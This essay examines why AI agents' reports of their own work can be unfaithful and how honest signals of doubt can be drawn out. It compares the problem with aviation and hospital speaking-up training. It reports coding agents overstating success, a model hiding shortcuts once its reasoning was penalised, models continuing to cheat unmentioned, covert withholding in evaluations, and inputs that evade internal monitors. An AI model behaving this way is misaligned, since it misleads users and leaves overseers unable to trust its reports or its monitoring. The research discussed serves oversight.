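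If a model makes 100 errors and detects 70 of them, it can report at most those 70, however honest it is. The same limit applies to incentives in economics. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) explains how someone who delegates work can design payments that make it worthwhile for an agent to reveal what it knows, but no payment can draw out information the agent doesn't have.

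The limit matters because people increasingly depend on AI agents' accounts of their own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against records of what the agents had done and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate collection of 339 such claims, which agents had admitted to after users objected, 69% overstated success.

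In one case, an agent said it had fixed a missing-table error in a database. It had added code to create the tables, but the code discarded every command because each one began with a comment. The agent discovered this only after the user restarted the server, got the same error and complained. An honest confession written before the complaint would probably have repeated the claim that the fix worked.

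But it could have said that nobody had tested the fix. An agent can often report what it has and hasn't checked even when it doesn't know something is wrong. Telling the user "I haven't restarted the server" would have been about as useful as expressing doubt, and much easier to get right.

Asking a model to explain how it reached a decision is less dependable. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models of several sizes on a decision task and asked them to describe how they were deciding. All of them learned the task about equally well. Their descriptions were moderately faithful at first but became less so, and only those of the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, began to recover during training.

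Training may help models notice more of their errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) studied a blind spot in which models fail to correct mistakes in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. Further training on examples that included errors and corrections reduced this blind spot by 76%. Almost none of the examples involved math, yet the improvement carried over to math problems. This is encouraging, but the models had the knowledge to correct these mistakes, so the result is only weak evidence about questions to which they never had the answer.

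Aviation investigators have flight recorders as well as whatever pilots are willing to report. Yang and colleagues built a similar check for coding agents, a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in an agent's report with the record of its actions. The detector scored 93% at separating faithful reports from unfaithful ones (macro-F1, which gives both kinds equal weight), about 13 points more than the same model scored when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. It would need other evidence to check a claim that left no trace in the record, such as a remembered fact.

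They also propose scoring an agent's report separately from its work, much as OpenAI does, but haven't tested the effect. They warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims would encourage agents to leave things out. For example, an agent could truthfully write "I edited the files" without telling the user whether the program works.

### What happens when training punishes the admission

Developers could easily penalize a confession by accident. Many models write out their reasoning before answering. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes what happened when a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to that reasoning, in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. A shortcut here means getting a good score without properly doing the task, such as writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't solve the problem.

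Shortcut-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less common during training. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who monitored only the reasoning might have thought the penalty was working.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the number of shortcuts rose at the same rate as the signs of them. At the start, it would have mentioned 89 shortcuts and left 11 unmentioned. By the end, it would have taken 126 and mentioned about 80, so the number left unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled to about 46.

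In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. OpenAI researchers had reported a similar effect in 2025. When they penalized a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it kept cheating but stopped writing about those plans. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

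Google's result concerns shortcuts, and a model that doesn't know something hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. I would still be surprised if expressions of doubt were unaffected, since the mechanism doesn't depend on what the text is about.

If a model tends to write doubts such as "I can't remember this date" in its reasoning before low-scoring answers, a training penalty that also affects the reasoning could teach it to stop writing the doubts while it continues to guess.

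### Crews that must speak and captains who must ask

In December 1978 a United airliner ran out of fuel while its captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem, and it crashed in Portland, Oregon, killing ten people. The other crew members knew that fuel was low but didn't press the captain hard enough about it. Investigators recommended training captains to involve their crews and the other crew members to be assertive. Airlines developed this into crew resource management.

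The training gives juniors a formula, commonly to get the captain's attention, state the concern, describe the problem, propose a solution and ask whether the captain agrees. Under the "two-challenge rule", a junior who gets no adequate response to two challenges has to take further action. Captains learn to brief the crew, ask for their views and say that they expect to be corrected. When everyone has to voice doubts, a first officer who does so is following procedure rather than accusing the captain.

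Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of this training in *Team Training in the Skies* (2001). Crews generally liked the training, and it tended to improve their attitudes and behavior, but the review couldn't establish whether it made flying safer. Accidents are so rare that even a large improvement would be hard to detect.

Hospitals have adopted similar training, and its effect is easier to measure there because they have more bad outcomes. Neily and colleagues (2010) studied surgery at 108 US veterans' hospitals. Annual mortality fell by 18% at the 74 hospitals that had trained their teams and by 7% at the 34 that hadn't yet trained theirs. The hospitals weren't assigned at random, and the program also introduced briefings and checklists, so speaking up may account for only part of the difference.

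Randomized trials have been less encouraging. Nielsen and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned 15 hospitals to teamwork training for their maternity staff or to a waiting list. Afterwards, 8.3% of deliveries at the trained hospitals had an adverse outcome, compared with 7.2% at the others, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Raemer and colleagues (2016) gave some anesthesiologists a workshop on speaking up, but in a simulated operation afterwards, they challenged their colleagues no more than anesthesiologists who hadn't taken it. A short course may teach people how to speak up without making them more willing to do it.

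### What developers' rules ask of models

The closest AI counterpart to these obligations is a developer's document on how its models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also compares Claude to a conscientious professional, who is honest about what they did, how confident they are and any mistakes they made.

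OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company has revised several times since 2024, is more procedural. Its rule of thumb is to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. It also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

The ranking is sensible, but it doesn't determine when a model should hedge and when it should abstain. That depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. The table shows two invented sets of points that both follow the ranking.

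| Outcome | Errors far worse when confident | Errors bad either way |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged and right | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −0.5 | −1 |
| Confident and wrong | −2 | −1.2 |
| **Best policy** | | |
| Abstain if the chance of being right is | below 38% | below 53% |
| Hedge if it is | 38% to 88% | 53% to 67% |
| Answer plainly if it is | above 88% | above 67% |

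A model that is 75% sure should hedge under the first set and answer plainly under the second. The constitution leaves even more to judgment, which lets Claude adapt to the situation but makes it harder to check whether a particular answer complied.

Written norms don't determine a model's behavior on their own. OpenAI released o4-mini and GPT-5-mini within months of each other, yet on SimpleQA o4-mini almost never abstained and GPT-5-mini usually did. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 gave about twice as many wrong answers as partial answers and abstentions combined, which seems inconsistent with a norm of not overstating confidence.

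Training a model directly on written rules can greatly change its behavior. In a 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models on rules that prohibited covert actions and required sharing relevant information with people. Covert actions, which included deliberately withholding or distorting information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. However, the trained models also became more likely to notice that they were being tested, which accounted for some of the improvement. The study didn't measure admissions of ignorance. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one on rules that include the passages on uncertainty and one on rules without them, and compare how well each copy's hedges matched its errors.

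### Leaders who ask, and then act

A leader's manner can have a large immediate effect on whether people speak up. Salazar and colleagues (2014) had 55 medical students assist in a simulated operation in which the surgeon made a mistake. When the surgeon had encouraged them to speak up, 82% did, compared with 30% when the surgeon had discouraged it.

In *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, Coutifaris and Grant (2022) randomly assigned some leaders to ask their teams for feedback and others to share criticism they had received. A year later, psychological safety had improved in the teams whose leaders shared criticism, but asking for feedback had no lasting effect. Interviews suggested that some leaders who asked for feedback became defensive or did not act on it.

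Asking staff about problems without acting on their answers may do harm. Tucker and Singer (2015) studied an 18-month program in which senior hospital managers visited wards, watched the work and asked staff about problems. Hospitals were randomly chosen to run the program, and on average it made performance worse. Work areas did better when they concentrated on easily solved problems, probably because more got fixed, and when a senior manager was responsible for making sure problems were fixed.

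Brykman and Raver (2021), in *Why employees hesitate to speak up at work*, agree that employees speak up more when leaders ask for their opinions and less when leaders reprimand people in public. But they also advise employees to gather evidence before speaking, and suggest that leaders ask for it, because their studies found that colleagues thought less of people who often spoke up with poor ideas. This is good advice for suggestions, but applying it to doubts would bring back the rule that you need solid data before you speak.

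An operator can prompt a model to express doubt, but Moon found that the wording may make it abstain more often without making it abstain on the right questions. Ignoring a model's warning doesn't make it less likely to warn again, as it might with staff, unless its memory contains a record of what happened. But approval feedback can still make later versions admit ignorance less often, so a company that wants honest signals has to monitor which responses its feedback buttons reward.

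Aradhyamath (2026), in *Opacity, Sycophancy, and the AI Governance Gap*, argues that responsibility should shift from developers to the organizations that decide how agents operate, because managers can't see inside an agent, approval feedback has trained it not to object, and people accept its output without really checking it. The paper presents no data, and models do object in some settings, such as when they report colleagues' misconduct. Still, a company can require a second check without waiting for a better model.

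### Reading doubt without asking for it

All of these remedies depend on the reporter's cooperation. When the reporter is a model, a developer can avoid that dependence by reading signs of doubt from the model's internal activity and showing them to the user. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this for long answers in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, using probes that flagged invented names, dates and citations as the model wrote them. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probes had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which is also slower.

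Internal readings can also predict what a model will do about an error. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model answered a question, judged its answer and then had a chance to change it. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had judged to be wrong, but only 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed. A probe of the model's activity just after the first answer predicted these judgments and changes at least as well as the model's stated confidence and other outward signs did.

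The probe was much worse at predicting whether the new answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.61. A user can therefore learn from an internal reading that an answer is doubtful, but not whether the model's second attempt deserves any more trust.

A probe can detect uncertainty that a model doesn't report only if the model's internal state reflects that uncertainty. Probes did poorly on errors that came from strong but misleading associations, and they often get worse on new kinds of questions. A display that doesn't flag such errors could make matters worse if users take the missing flag as confirmation, as people in one experiment may have done with unmarked words.

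Developers may also make the signal unreliable by training on it. If they penalize a model whenever a probe detects doubt, the model can score better by guessing less or by representing its doubts in a way the probe misses. Google's accident is an example of the second outcome in written reasoning. Internal activity can also evade monitoring. Bailey and colleagues (2024) found inputs that cut the share of harmful requests caught by internal monitors from 100% to 0%, while the model still usually complied. Those inputs were deliberate attacks, and ordinary training may do less damage, but a developer who trains against one probe should keep a second out of training to check the first.

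Lack of access is a more ordinary obstacle. A company that rents a closed model can usually see its text and perhaps some word probabilities, but not its activations. Only the developer can read those, and users will learn the result only if the developer displays a warning that may make its product look less reliable than a competitor's.
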